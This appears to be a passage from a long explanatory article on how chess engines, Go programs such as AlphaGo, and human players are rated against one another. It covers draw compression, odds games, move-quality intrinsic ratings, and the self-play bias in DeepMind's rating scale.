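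A newer project is trying to build the missing bridge with online games. Computer Chess Index (2026) found in May that the relation between its engine ratings and Lichess ratings was roughly

$$\text{Lichess} \approx \frac{\text{CCI}}{1.8225} + 987$$

so 100 points on its engine scale correspond to only about 55 on Lichess. An engine at 3,600 would come out at about 2,960. The project saw reasons for caution and had not yet applied the formula to its list.

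Ratings based on long chains of comparisons can be wrong even when every player is an engine. In an experiment from January 2023, Kominek rated several versions of Stockfish on a scale anchored to an older engine's CCRL rating. Each version played many different opponents at search budgets of up to about 262,000 positions a move. At larger budgets, up to 537 million positions, it played only copies of itself with different budgets. Stockfish 10 and 11 rose past 4,000, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3,600. Yet Kominek says Stockfish 15.1 would easily beat Stockfish 10 at the same budget. The older versions were better at beating weaker copies of themselves, and because few games connected the versions, their ratings ended up above those of the stronger, newer ones. The usual error bars did not reflect this error because they cover only chance variation in the results.

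### How draws squeeze the top

Strong engines usually draw when they start from a balanced opening. In January 2026 Schröder ran a new version of Stockfish through 27,000 games, reported in *Diary STC rating list*, and 16,705 of them were drawn. In its 3,000 games against a development version of Reckless, Stockfish won 670, drew 2,074 and lost 256. That is a score of 56.9%, or a lead of 48 rating points. If the draws in those 3,000 games were left out, Stockfish's score would be 72% and its lead 167 points.

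Some draws set a hard limit on the gap. Suppose the weaker engine can hold a fraction $q$ of the games however strong its opponent becomes. The stronger engine can score at most $1 - q/2$, so the largest possible rating difference is

$$D_{\max} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{2-q}{q}$$

If half the games are certain to be drawn, the stronger engine can be rated at most 191 points above its opponent. The limit falls to 70 points if 80% are certain draws, and to 35 if 90% are. Kominek found such a limit in his experiment. Starting with version 12, which introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions, Stockfish could always draw from some of his starting positions, even with a much smaller search budget than its opponent. Longer thinking time has a similar effect, which helps explain why ratings are more spread out at blitz.

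CCRL's rating software, BayesElo, has compressed the top further. A federation updates each player's rating after an event, but BayesElo fits all the ratings at once to the whole collection of games. It also treats a draw as an outcome with its own probability. Leaving aside the advantage of the first move, an engine $D$ points stronger than its opponent has

$$P_{\text{win}} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(d-D)/400}}, \qquad P_{\text{loss}} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(d+D)/400}}$$

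and draws take up the rest. The parameter $d$ sets how common draws are. A little algebra shows that the probability of a draw equals $P_{\text{win}} \times P_{\text{loss}}$ times a constant that doesn't depend on $D$. Each draw therefore pulls the fitted ratings together as strongly as a win and a loss combined, which is two games' worth of evidence that the players are equal. For an engine with 20 wins, 75 draws and 5 losses, the ordinary Elo formula gives a lead of about 53 points. BayesElo with its default settings gives about 40.

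In January 2024 CCRL stopped using the default value of $d$ and let the software estimate it from the games, which changed the ratings even though no engine's play had changed. Marcel Vanthoor, who developed the engine Rustic, was puzzled, and wrote in *CCRL rating list* (2024) that many weaker engines had suddenly lost about 120 points while Stockfish seemed to have gained about 50. Kaufman welcomed the wider spread but expected the top ratings to remain compressed. In *CCRL question re bayeselo*, a poster named Michel objects that the model makes the frequency of draws depend only on the difference between two ratings, when in practice strong engines draw far more often than weak ones.

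Unbalanced openings make decisive games more common again. The tester picks a starting position in which one side is close to winning, and the two engines play it twice, once from each side. If the stronger engine wins with the better side and draws with the worse one, it scores 1½ points out of 2, whereas a balanced opening might have led to two draws. An engine that did this in every pair would score 75%, which corresponds to a 191-point rating lead. Kominek suggests scoring each pair of games as a single result, which would raise the limit again because 1½–½ would then count as a win.

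CCRL has kept to balanced openings. In Wolfgang's *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024), CCRL tester Graham Banks accepts that the top engines' ratings bunch together as a result, because the engines search so deeply that they have difficulty beating each other. One-sided openings are a more efficient way to find out which of two engines is better, but they make the ratings less like human ratings, since people usually play from the normal starting position.

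### Is there a ceiling near 4,000?

Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, predicted in the company's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) that the nature of chess will keep any engine from passing a rating of 4,000, even on a supercomputer.

The nature of chess gives reason to expect a limit. Nearly everyone believes that the starting position is a draw with best play, as Regan notes, although nobody has proved it. If so, a perfect player could only draw with an engine that makes no losing mistakes from the openings in use, and would gain no rating advantage over it. Kominek's newer Stockfish versions levelled off near 3,600 however long they searched, as one would expect near such a limit.

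But the limit has no fixed number, because it depends on the anchor, the time allowed, the openings and the software. Sixteen engines had already exceeded Friedel's figure on one scale by September 2026, with ratings above 4,000 on CCRL's Chess960 list. They were no closer to perfect play than the same engines on the 40/15 list. Chess960 games start from shuffled positions and are rated in a separate pool. A claim about 4,000 can be tested only if it names the list and its conditions.

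### Giving a grandmaster a knight

Odds games are another way to compare modern engines with people. The engine starts without a pawn, a knight or more to give the human a reasonable chance, as handicap stones do in Go. In January 2016 Komodo beat Nakamura 2½–1½ over four games with different odds, such as a missing pawn or a rook given up for a knight. In 2020 it gave the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon a knight in each of six games and lost 5–1. The two results suggest that, for a grandmaster with time to think, the fair handicap for an engine of that period was between a pawn and a knight.

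Smerdon's score corresponds to a lead of 280 points over Komodo without its knight. With only six games, the margin of error is about 370 points either way (ignoring draws), so it isn't quite certain that he was stronger than Komodo at those odds. Even if the figure were exact, calculating the rating of Komodo with all its pieces would require adding the value of a knight in rating points, which varies with the skill of the players. An extra knight wins almost every game between grandmasters, but it may change the results of beginners only moderately, because they constantly leave pieces undefended. The value also depends on the clock, because a player with five minutes is more likely to lose the extra knight by mistake.

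Researchers could measure the knight's worth in games between engines, but this would rely on the same engine scale that the odds match was meant to check. They could also use engine evaluations. Kaufman, in *CCRL question re bayeselo*, considers those of recent engines accurate enough up to knight odds but thinks they are unreliable beyond that. He guesses that training gives little weight to positions that one side wins more than 99% of the time.

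This weakness also affects play, because an ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will reply as well as it would itself. When it starts a rook down, it rates a move that loses slowly about the same as one that sets a human difficult problems. Volunteers on the Leela project have trained networks for odds games, and people can play against them on Lichess. If these networks do better than Komodo did, part of the gain will come from skill at complicating lost positions against people, which equal games between engines hardly test. Odds matches can show whether engines are getting better at beating humans from a fixed handicap, but they can't be used to convert 3,600 into a FIDE rating.

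### Weakened engines as rungs

Researchers often need opponents of roughly human strength, and weakening a strong engine is a convenient way to make them. Stockfish has skill levels from 0 to 20. It analyses the position, adds random amounts to the scores of its leading candidate moves, and plays the move that then scores highest. The random amounts are larger at lower levels, so it picks inferior moves more often. Its developers rate the lowest level at about 1,320. They set this scale by having Stockfish play other engines and anchored it to a CCRL blitz list, so the 1,320 does not come from games against people with that rating.

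*Mixture of Masters* rated its models over 600 games against engine levels 0 to 5. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, trained a version of Meta's language model Llama on chess positions and estimated its rating at 2630, which they call grandmaster level. The model played 1,000 games against each of levels 0 to 10. That many games leave little sampling error, but they do not show that the model could match grandmasters, whose mistakes are very different from a weakened engine's random ones.

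Komodo's levels are better linked to human ratings, because thousands of Chess.com members have played them. Kaufman estimates a level's rating as about 700 plus 100 times the level number, but he trusts the ratings of only the first fifteen or so levels. The top levels' Chess.com ratings are too low, because some members secretly use other engines to beat them. Kolasani and colleagues used similar levels of Komodo's successor, Dragon, to rate language models.

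### Models trained to imitate people

A different approach trains a network to predict the move a person of a given rating would play. The network learns from millions of online games, takes the players' ratings as part of its input and assigns a probability to every legal move. The best-known series is Maia, which began with the 2020 paper *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. By late 2026 its current version, Maia-3, had two main competitors, Allie 2.0 and Chessbook-1.

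The most detailed comparison is in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* by Marcus (2026), who developed Chessbook-1 and uses it for training games on his own chess site. He tested all three programs on Lichess games from September 2026, after their training data ended. On 28,000 blitz positions, Allie's first choice matched the human's move 57.5% of the time and the other two matched it 57.3% of the time, a statistical tie. Stockfish limited to the player's rating matched only 24% to 40%, so the imitators are much better than a weakened engine for anyone who wants an opponent that makes human moves.

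A model can predict people's moves well without playing at their strength. If it always plays the most likely move, it can be stronger than the people it imitates, because players make different blunders and the most popular move is often sound. Choosing moves at random according to their probabilities avoids this but can introduce strange blunders. Marcus gives the example of a model that gives good moves a total probability of 95% and strange blunders 5%, which would look accurate on a test of single moves but still blunder about twice in a 40-move game.

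His results for playing strength vary much more between models than his results for prediction. On a scale from 0 to 100, he grades Chessbook-1 at 81, Maia-3 at 56 and Allie 2.0 at 48. He reports that Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings and that Allie's strength drifts at both ends of the range. Maia-3 was at a disadvantage outside blitz because its training data included only blitz games and excluded everything after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds.

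Marcus built one of the three models and devised the grades, so someone without a competing product needs to confirm the ranking. The faults he describes are plausible and easy to check. An independent tester could set each model to ratings of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, have it play several hundred people with those ratings, and see whether it scores half the points.

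## Can skill be read from the moves instead of the results?

A rating based on results requires games between the players or a chain of common opponents. José Raúl Capablanca, world champion in the 1920s, never played Garry Kasparov, and Deep Blue can no longer play anyone. But their games survive, and engines are now strong enough to grade the moves.

### From centipawn loss to a rating

Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is the score of the best available move minus the score of the move played. If the best move would keep a player 40 centipawns ahead and the move played leaves the position even, the loss is 40.

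A simple average of these losses counts every centipawn equally. As *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) explains, losing 100 centipawns in a level position can turn a draw into a loss, but losing them in an overwhelmingly won position changes nothing. One remedy is to convert the engine's scores into winning chances and measure how far each move lowers them. The right conversion depends on the players' strength. Regan found that the curve relating an engine's score to the points players went on to earn was about 60% steeper for players rated in the 2600s than for those in the 1600s, because stronger players waste fewer advantages.

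In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) built a fuller method that takes account of all the moves a player could have chosen. They used the engine Rybka 3 to score up to 50 legal moves in each position, which took six to eight hours of processor time per game. They skipped the first eight turns, repeated positions, and positions where one side led by more than three pawns.

Regan and Haworth then scaled the losses, because they concluded that people judge differences relative to the overall advantage. Strong players' average error is almost twice as large when they are half a pawn ahead as when the game is level, and larger still when they are half a pawn behind. It seems unlikely that masters play half as well with a small lead. On the new scale, going from level to a pawn down counts as ln 2, or 0.69, while going from three pawns ahead to two counts as only 0.29.

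The next step is a model of how a player chooses. If $p_0$ is the probability of playing the best move and $\delta_i$ is the scaled loss of move $i$, the probability of playing that move is

$$p_i = p_0^{\,\exp\left[(\delta_i/s)^c\right]}$$

and the probabilities must add up to 1. The parameter $s$, for sensitivity, is small for a player who notices small differences between moves. The parameter $c$, for consistency, is large for one who reliably avoids bad moves. Suppose a level position has only two legal moves, one of them a pawn worse than the other. With the fitted values, a 2700 player has a 10% chance of choosing the worse move and a 1600 player has a 21% chance.

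Regan and Haworth fitted the model to more than 6,000 games in which both players were rated close to the same round number, from 1600 to 2700. These are some of the results for 2006–2009:

| Players' rating | $s$ | $c$ | Moves matching Rybka's first choice | Average scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
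| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

To rate someone new, the researcher fits $s$ and $c$ to that player's moves and calculates how much such a player would lose per move, on average, over a fixed set of world championship positions. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, convert that expected loss $L$ into an intrinsic performance rating:

$$\text{IPR} = 3571 - 15413\,L$$

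An extra hundredth of a scaled pawn per move therefore costs about 154 rating points.

### How precise is it?

Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, points out that a professional who plays 50 games in a year makes about 1,500 important decisions. However, a move carries much less information than a result, since many moves are easy and players of very different strength choose the same ones. At the nine-round Canadian Open in 2011, the Cuban grandmaster Walter Arencibia earned an intrinsic rating of 2723 from 273 moves, with a 95% range of 2398 to 3049. Regan had widened that range by a factor of 1.4 because early tests suggested that the model's error bars were too narrow. A rating based on the results of nine games, with an even score, would have a narrower range of about 227 points either side, even ignoring draws.

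Grading moves therefore doesn't remove the uncertainty of a short match. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the opponents' ratings, so it can compare players from separate pools or different centuries. It is also accurate on average when there are enough moves. Regan's combined rating for world championship matches from 1972 to 2010, based on 20,934 moves, was 2735, while the players' official ratings averaged 2734.

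### Have chess ratings inflated?

In 1981 Anatoly Karpov topped the world list with a rating of 2695. Thirty years later, 45 players were rated 2700 or higher, and many chess fans concluded that ratings had inflated. If so, a 2600 player from the 1970s should have made better moves than a 2600 player from the 2000s.

The grades show no consistent difference of this kind. Players rated 2600 in 1976–1979 had an intrinsic rating of 2647, against 2611 for those in 2006–2009. The earlier group also scored higher at 2500 (2559 to 2510), but lower at 2400 (2397 to 2422) and 2300 (2277 to 2293). Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 40 to 60 points, so the method could miss a small drift, but inflation of 100 points or more would probably have shown up. Most of the new 2700 players seem to have earned their ratings by playing better.

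Some of that improvement comes from memorising openings that engines have already checked, and skipping the first eight turns doesn't remove all of it. Regan and colleagues reply that they rate the moves on the board, wherever the player learned them. That is a fair answer about rating inflation, but memorisation matters more when judging which champion was the greatest.

### Capablanca, Kramnik and a weak judge

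*Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) used the engine Crafty to grade more than 37,000 positions from the title matches of fourteen world champions. Capablanca's moves lost the least value on average, by Crafty's evaluations. He also tended to reach simple positions, which are easier to play accurately, so Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex ones. Vladimir Kramnik came first by that measure.

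Crafty was rated only about 2620, well below many of the champions. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, the computer scientist Søren Riis (2006) objected that the study had only found the champion who played most like Crafty, and he compared the engine to a tone-deaf judge of composers. When Kasparov played a crushing bishop move against Nigel Short in 2001, Crafty scored it more than two pawns below its own best move and did not rank it among its top twenty.

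Guid and Bratko's reply, printed with Riis's review, was that a weak judge can still put players in the right order. Suppose three players find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the judge finds it 70% of the time. If there are $n$ equally likely mistakes in each position, a player who is right with probability $p$ will agree with a judge who is right with probability $p_c$ in a share of positions equal to

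$$p' = p\,p_c + \frac{(1-p)(1-p_c)}{n}$$

With ten possible mistakes, the three players score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All the scores are too low, but the order is correct.

The argument assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the players'. Riis's examples suggest otherwise, since Crafty made mistakes in the kind of deep attack that Kasparov was good at. In the extreme case, a player who always chose the judge's move would score 100% but be right only 70% of the time.

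In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko repeated the Crafty analysis with three stronger engines. Capablanca still ranked ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Wilhelm Steinitz, with every engine and at every search depth. But Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov ahead of Karpov, reversing Crafty's order, and rated Bobby Fischer much more favorably than Crafty had. Large differences between champions seem to hold when the engine changes, but close rankings may not.

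Intrinsic ratings can also place early masters on the modern scale without the arbitrary 2,000 points that Elo added in his example. Regan rates Paul Morphy's 59 most important games at 2344, about 350 points below the figure from Elo's example. Ratings from short matches are imprecise, however. Morphy beat Adolf Anderssen 8–3 in their 1858 match, but the ratings based on their moves were almost identical, at 2124 and 2122, with error margins of more than 400 points.

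Champions' accuracy has improved over time, and *Exact, Exacting*, an article on average centipawn loss in title matches, shows a further gain from about 2007, as players used engines more. Chessdom's *Chess Twitter* reports an analysis by Mehmet Ismail, who added up the points that players should have lost through their mistakes. By this measure, the early champions lost more than one point per game. Viswanathan Anand lost only 0.43, the best figure of any champion, according to ChessBase's *Discussion about the level of play at the World Championship match*. Ismail's other measure, which also rewards well-judged risks, puts Magnus Carlsen first. These comparisons are good evidence of who made the best moves but much weaker evidence of who had the most talent, because later champions could learn from earlier ones and from engines.

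### Deep Blue's moves

Regan rated Deep Blue's play in 1997 at 2850, based on 205 moves, with a margin of error of 190 points. This is close to the 2878 implied by the match score. The two methods use different information from the same six games, so their agreement gives some support to both estimates, although neither is precise.

The moves don't show that Deep Blue had improved since 1996. Regan rates the 1996 version at 2915, with a margin of error of 200 points. That is 65 points higher than the later version, even though the 1996 version lost its match 4–2 and IBM then spent a year strengthening it. The 65-point difference is much smaller than its own margin of error, about 275 points.

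A hobbyist's estimate suggests the opposite. In *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, JBNielsen used Rybka 4, with thirty seconds for each move, and arrived at 2713 for 1996 and 2837 for 1997, though he warned readers not to take the experiment too seriously. His figures for single games vary widely. In the first game of 1996, he rated Deep Blue 3123 and Kasparov 2168.

Grading moves also leaves out Kasparov's premature resignation in game 2 of the 1997 match, because a resignation isn't a move. When Nielsen counted it as a blunder, Kasparov's rating for that game was 1026.

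### Quiet games and weak opponents

The first match between Karpov and Kasparov, which began in 1984, shows how much quiet games can raise ratings calculated from moves. The players' official ratings averaged 2710. Regan rates their combined play at 2588 in the first nine games and 3002 in the next twenty, all but one of which were draws. The later games were also shorter, with about 21 graded moves per player instead of 33. The players had probably become more cautious and given each other fewer difficult decisions, since they had not improved by 400 points in a few weeks.

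Playing a much weaker opponent can also raise a player's intrinsic rating. Hitech, a chess machine, earned an intrinsic rating of 3085 when it beat Arnold Denker 3½–½, but only 2495 in seven games at open tournaments in 1988. Each rating has a margin of error of about 275 points, so chance could explain some of the gap. Regan and colleagues found the same tendency at the Canadian Open, where the leading players' ratings were lower when calculated only from games against opponents rated 2400 or higher.

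The state of the game also affects centipawn loss. *Ailed* (2026) reports that players rated 1100 lost more centipawns when they were behind than when they were ahead, because the winning side usually has several moves of similar quality. Being behind often therefore worsens a player's plain average. Regan's scaling reduces this distortion.

These weaknesses would matter more if move grades counted towards official ratings. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) proposes using centipawn loss in rating updates, so that a newcomer's rating settles sooner. Players could then protect their ratings by aiming for dull positions.

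### When the player is as good as the judge

Suppose a player and an engine each find the best move 95% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. When they disagree, the engine is wrong about half the time, but the method counts every disagreement as the player's error. If the engine found the best move 99% of the time, it would be wrong in only about one disagreement in six. A player stronger than the engine is penalised mostly for moves that the engine misjudges.

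Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka 3, at the search depth they used, played at a strength of 2650 to 2700, which is below the ratings of the best players in their data. They had hoped to use an engine much stronger than any human, but deeper searches would have taken too long. The formula gives a rating of 3571 to a player whose moves never lose any value in Rybka's evaluation, but Regan thinks the method probably stops distinguishing between players somewhere below 3100.

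His ratings of later engines seem to show this limit. He rates the winners of the 2013 and 2015 world computer championships at 2995 and 2970, about the same as Deep Fritz in its 2006 match against Kramnik (2985), even though engines had improved greatly in those years. Using today's Stockfish would give much better ratings of grandmasters, but there is no clearly stronger engine with which to rate Stockfish.

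### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) argue in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* that a Go program no better than people could not detect an improvement in their play. They used a much stronger program to grade 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. The average move lowered the player's winning probability by 3.5 percentage points. Play did not improve much in the months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, when professionals could see only the moves AlphaGo had chosen. It improved clearly after October 2017, when open-source programs let them see how a strong program evaluated the alternatives.

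*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is a longer study, covering 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. The Go program KataGo compared the winning probability after each move with the probability after its own choice. Move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. The move in each game that first departed from all earlier recorded games improved by about 1.1 percentage points on average, and all the other moves by about 0.6. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if gains of 0.6 points simply add up, they are worth about 18 points against an opponent who has not improved.

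Memorising KataGo's top moves would not explain the whole rise in move quality. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had departed from all previously recorded sequences by move 21.

The statistical model gives each player a separate baseline, so the trend mainly reflects how the same people's play changed from year to year. If each generation started out stronger than the last, much of that progress would appear in the baselines, and the trend before 2016 could still look flat. The later rise is therefore good evidence that established professionals improved. Some of it may still come from players adopting the style of programs like KataGo, and the study does not convert the gain into a rating or a dan grade.

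### Mahjong review programs

Programs such as Mortal and NAGA can grade Mahjong players' games too. The program goes through the record of a game and, at each turn, evaluates the possible discards and calls using only what the player could see at the time. It then shows where the player chose differently and how much higher it rated its own choice. A good discard gets a good grade even if the next tile drawn is unlucky, so the grade depends much less on luck than the result does. As in chess, though, the grade measures agreement with one program, and a player with a sound but different style may score lower than a weaker player who has learned to copy the program.

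## How was AlphaGo placed above human Go players?

DeepMind's AlphaGo played about 80 games against professionals between October 2015 and May 2017. These games leave no real doubt that its later versions were stronger than any human. They are much weaker evidence of how much stronger, because DeepMind based AlphaGo's highest ratings on games between versions of the program.

### Grades and handicap stones

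In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. Black moves first, so White receives extra points called komi. In AlphaGo's matches komi was 7.5 points, and the half point ruled out draws.

Amateur Go players measure skill in handicap stones. A beginner starts at around 30 kyu, works down to 1 kyu and then climbs through the dan grades from 1 dan. Each grade is worth about one stone. When a 2 dan plays a 5 dan, the weaker player starts with three black stones on the board, and the game should be roughly even. If the weaker player keeps winning, the gap is smaller than three grades, so any two players can check their grades by playing handicap games.

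Each added handicap stone is also worth a fairly steady 12.5 to 16.5 points, as estimated with the open-source program KataGo and reported in Nordic Go Dojo's *Table*. The lead in amateur games often changes by more than that, so a stone helps the weaker player without deciding the game.

Professionals have separate grades, from 1 to 9 dan, which are much closer together in strength than amateur grades. If an amateur grade is 100 points, or one stone, a professional grade was traditionally about 35 points and is now less than 30, according to *Professional Go handicaps*. Under the old customs, the weaker player received a plain two-stone handicap only when the players were five grades apart. At 35 points per grade, the top and bottom professional grades are 2.8 stones apart, close to the estimate of about three in 361points' *Thoughts on AlphaGo*, an essay by a Go player. Whole stones are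 therefore too coarse to separate most professionals.

As with an extra knight in chess, the value of a stone in rating points also rises with the players' skill.

### Six dan on a Go server

Early Go programs were so weak that people measured them in games with very large handicaps. The British Go Journal's *AlphaGo* reports that Go Intellect, which won the 1994 World Computer Go Championship, lost all three games against young players despite a 15-stone handicap. In 1998 very strong players could still beat programs while giving them 25 to 30 stones. The Ing Foundation's sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament with its million-dollar prize unclaimed. Programs had won only the smaller prizes for games with handicaps of 11 or more stones.

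Programs improved quickly in the following decade through Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many ways the game could continue. By 2015 the best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached 6 dan on KGS, an online server with amateur grades. The open-source program Pachi had reached 2 dan, and the older GnuGo 5 kyu. According to 361points, the best programs were about three stones below the weakest professionals, and most people expected it to take about ten more years to close that gap.

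### How DeepMind built its scale

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) rated AlphaGo through a tournament against other programs, with five seconds per move. They calculated the ratings with BayesElo, the software that CCRL uses for chess engines. They anchored the scale to Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan, who was rated 2,908 on goratings.org.

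Fan played AlphaGo ten times in October 2015. AlphaGo won all five formal games, in which each side had an hour plus overtime. It won only three of the five informal games, in which the players had about 30 seconds per move. Silver and colleagues added all ten results to the tournament and ignored the differences in time limits. The link to human ratings was therefore a score of 8–2, which corresponds to a gap of

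$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{8}{2} \approx 241$$

and a rating of 3,149. The published figure was 3,140, or 3,144 in a later paper. Ten games leave a margin of about 269 points either way, so the human games alone place this version anywhere from roughly 2,880 to 3,420. The formal 5–0 result would have set no upper limit at all.

AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 even games against other Go programs, so Silver and colleagues gave some of them four stones to get more informative results. They rated each program with this handicap as a separate player. AlphaGo still won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. White kept its komi, so the four stones were worth three free moves instead of the usual three and a half.

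The 2016 paper equates one KGS grade with roughly 230 rating points, but its own results suggest a smaller number. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and Pachi 1,298, and they were four grades apart on KGS, which makes about 158 points per grade. The server grades may have belonged to different versions of the programs, so the labels that match ratings to human grades are approximate.

A year later Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, extended the scale to newer versions of AlphaGo. They kept four programs (the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo) at their earlier ratings and ran another tournament at five seconds per move. They also included the results of AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because its ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

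| Version | Rating | Human opponents | Score | Time limits against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Fan Hui, October 2015 | 5–0 | 1 hour plus overtime |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 | 2 hours plus overtime |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Online opponents, December 2016 to January 2017 | 60–0 | mostly about 30 seconds per move |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Ke Jie, May 2017 | 3–0 | long |
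| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | None | – | – |

DeepMind gave no separate rating for the copy of Master that played Ke Jie, so the table repeats Master's general rating. The calculation left out Master's 63 wins against people, and Zero had no games against people to include, so both ratings depend on games between programs.

The ratings also apply to particular hardware. The Fan version ran on 176 graphics processors and the Lee version on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips, while Master and Zero each used only four of those chips.

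### What 4–1 implies

Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles and dominated the game for a decade. AlphaGo beat him 4–1, the same 80% score as its 8–2 result against Fan Hui, so this match also implies a gap of about 241 points, with a standard error of 194. The 95% interval runs from about 140 points below Lee to 622 above him. Because the standard error is only a rough guide for so few games, an exact binomial calculation gives a wider interval, from about 160 below to 920 above. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have won by 4–1 or better in 19% of matches.

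Silver and colleagues gave no rating for Lee Sedol, so the match can't confirm or contradict AlphaGo's published rating of 3,739. Subtracting 241 points from that rating puts Lee at about 3,498. The 2017 calculation must have assumed some rating for him, since five games against an unrated opponent would hardly have placed AlphaGo on a human scale.

Expert opinion before the match against Lee had been a poor guide to AlphaGo's strength. Huang (2016), *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, announced the win over Fan Hui on a mailing list, and the replies include a second-hand summary of what Chinese players thought of the published games. Ke Jie gave AlphaGo less than a 5% chance against Lee. Mi Yuting, another world champion, compared it to a high-level amateur, while Li Jie, a former member of the national team, thought it was at professional level. They were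 judging the October version, which DeepMind then spent five months improving.

The result did not settle the argument either. According to 361points, many professionals concluded that Lee had lost partly because he expected a weaker opponent and changed his style. He won only game 4, with a surprising move in a complicated position, and the move should have failed against correct replies. As with Kasparov in 1997, the score measured how Lee played against an unfamiliar machine, and he may have played below his usual level.

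### Sixty straight wins

Master's online games are much stronger evidence. A player with a 516-point advantage would win 60 games in a row one time in twenty, so Master was probably at least that far above its average opponent. The game archive *AlphaGo* lists five wins over Park Junghwan and three over Ke Jie, both among the best players in the world. It also lists weaker opponents, such as Nie Weiping, who was long past his peak. Some of the names behind the server accounts are guesses.

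The time limits explain little of the result. 361points reports professional estimates that players lose two to four points per game when playing fast, well under the value of one stone. Opponents resigned 45 of the 60 games. Master won two others by half a point, but those margins don't show how close the games were. AlphaGo's leads often shrank near the end because it chose whichever move gave it the best chance of winning, even when that move gave away points.

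AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in all three games of their match in May 2017, winning the first by half a point. Three straight wins are weak evidence by themselves, since a player rated 94 Elo points below the opponent would win three in a row one time in twenty. Ke also departed from his usual style. Hassabis and Silver (2017) write in *AlphaGo's next move* that he began the first game with an opening that AlphaGo favoured and people rarely played. AlphaGo also beat a team of five leading Chinese professionals who consulted one another during the game.

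These results fit Master's published rating of 4,858, but they also fit much lower ratings. The published rating would put Master about 1,360 points above the 3,498 inferred for Lee Sedol, and a player of Lee's strength would beat it in roughly one game in 2,500. With an advantage of 800 points, Master would still win 60 games in a row more than half the time.

### Zero's 89–11 score

AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself, without human examples. After 40 days of training it beat Master 89–11 in a match with two hours per side, plus overtime. The score implies a gap of

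$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{89}{11} \approx 363$$

with a margin of 109 points either way. The published ratings, from the tournament at five seconds per move, differ by 327. That gap predicts a score of about 87–13, so the two measurements agree well despite the very different time limits.

An earlier copy of Zero, with a smaller network and three days of training, beat the Lee version 100–0 under the same match conditions. By the one-in-twenty rule, that puts it at least 607 points ahead. The ranking of the versions is therefore secure, and so is the size of the gap between Zero and Master in games against each other, but that gap might be much smaller in games against humans.

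### Why games between relatives exaggerate

Games between related programs can overstate an improvement because the programs play in much the same way. A new version that looks slightly further ahead than its predecessor can win nearly every game by exploiting the same kinds of mistake. Looking further ahead may help less against other opponents, which make different mistakes and pose different problems.

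The 2016 paper contains a direct illustration. Besides the full program, the tournament included a version without the value network, the part that estimates each side's chance of winning from a position. Both versions played Crazy Stone and Zen with four handicap stones, as well as each other:

| Opponent | Full AlphaGo's score | Score without the value network | Value network's gain in rating points |
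|---|---|---|---|
| Each other | 95% | 5% | 511 |
| Crazy Stone, four stones | 77% | 53% | 189 |
| Zen, four stones | 86% | 67% | 192 |

The gains in the last column come from applying the Elo formula to the scores. The value network added about 511 points when AlphaGo played a closely related version of itself, but about 190 against either outside program. The margins of error on the two smaller figures are roughly 100 and 130 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Results may differ between handicap and even games, but the versions with and without the value network gave the same handicap.

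Faster hardware can create the same problem. In another of the paper's tests, AlphaGo gained 709 points when it ran on eight graphics processors instead of one. That gain came from games between copies of AlphaGo, and nobody measured it against people.

AlphaGo Zero's training method also favored networks that beat earlier versions. Each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55%. A 55% score corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, so 32 such promotions would add up to more than 1,100 points without a single game against any other opponent. DeepMind didn't calculate the final ratings this way, but the example shows how quickly small gains over a predecessor can accumulate.

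At a press conference in May 2017, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaGo playing against itself "is not going to expose its weaknesses", because it would fix those during training (transcript in Sohu, 2017). DeepMind therefore had to test it against the best human players. The Ke Jie match was the last such test, since the company retired AlphaGo from competition immediately afterwards.

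### Three stones stronger

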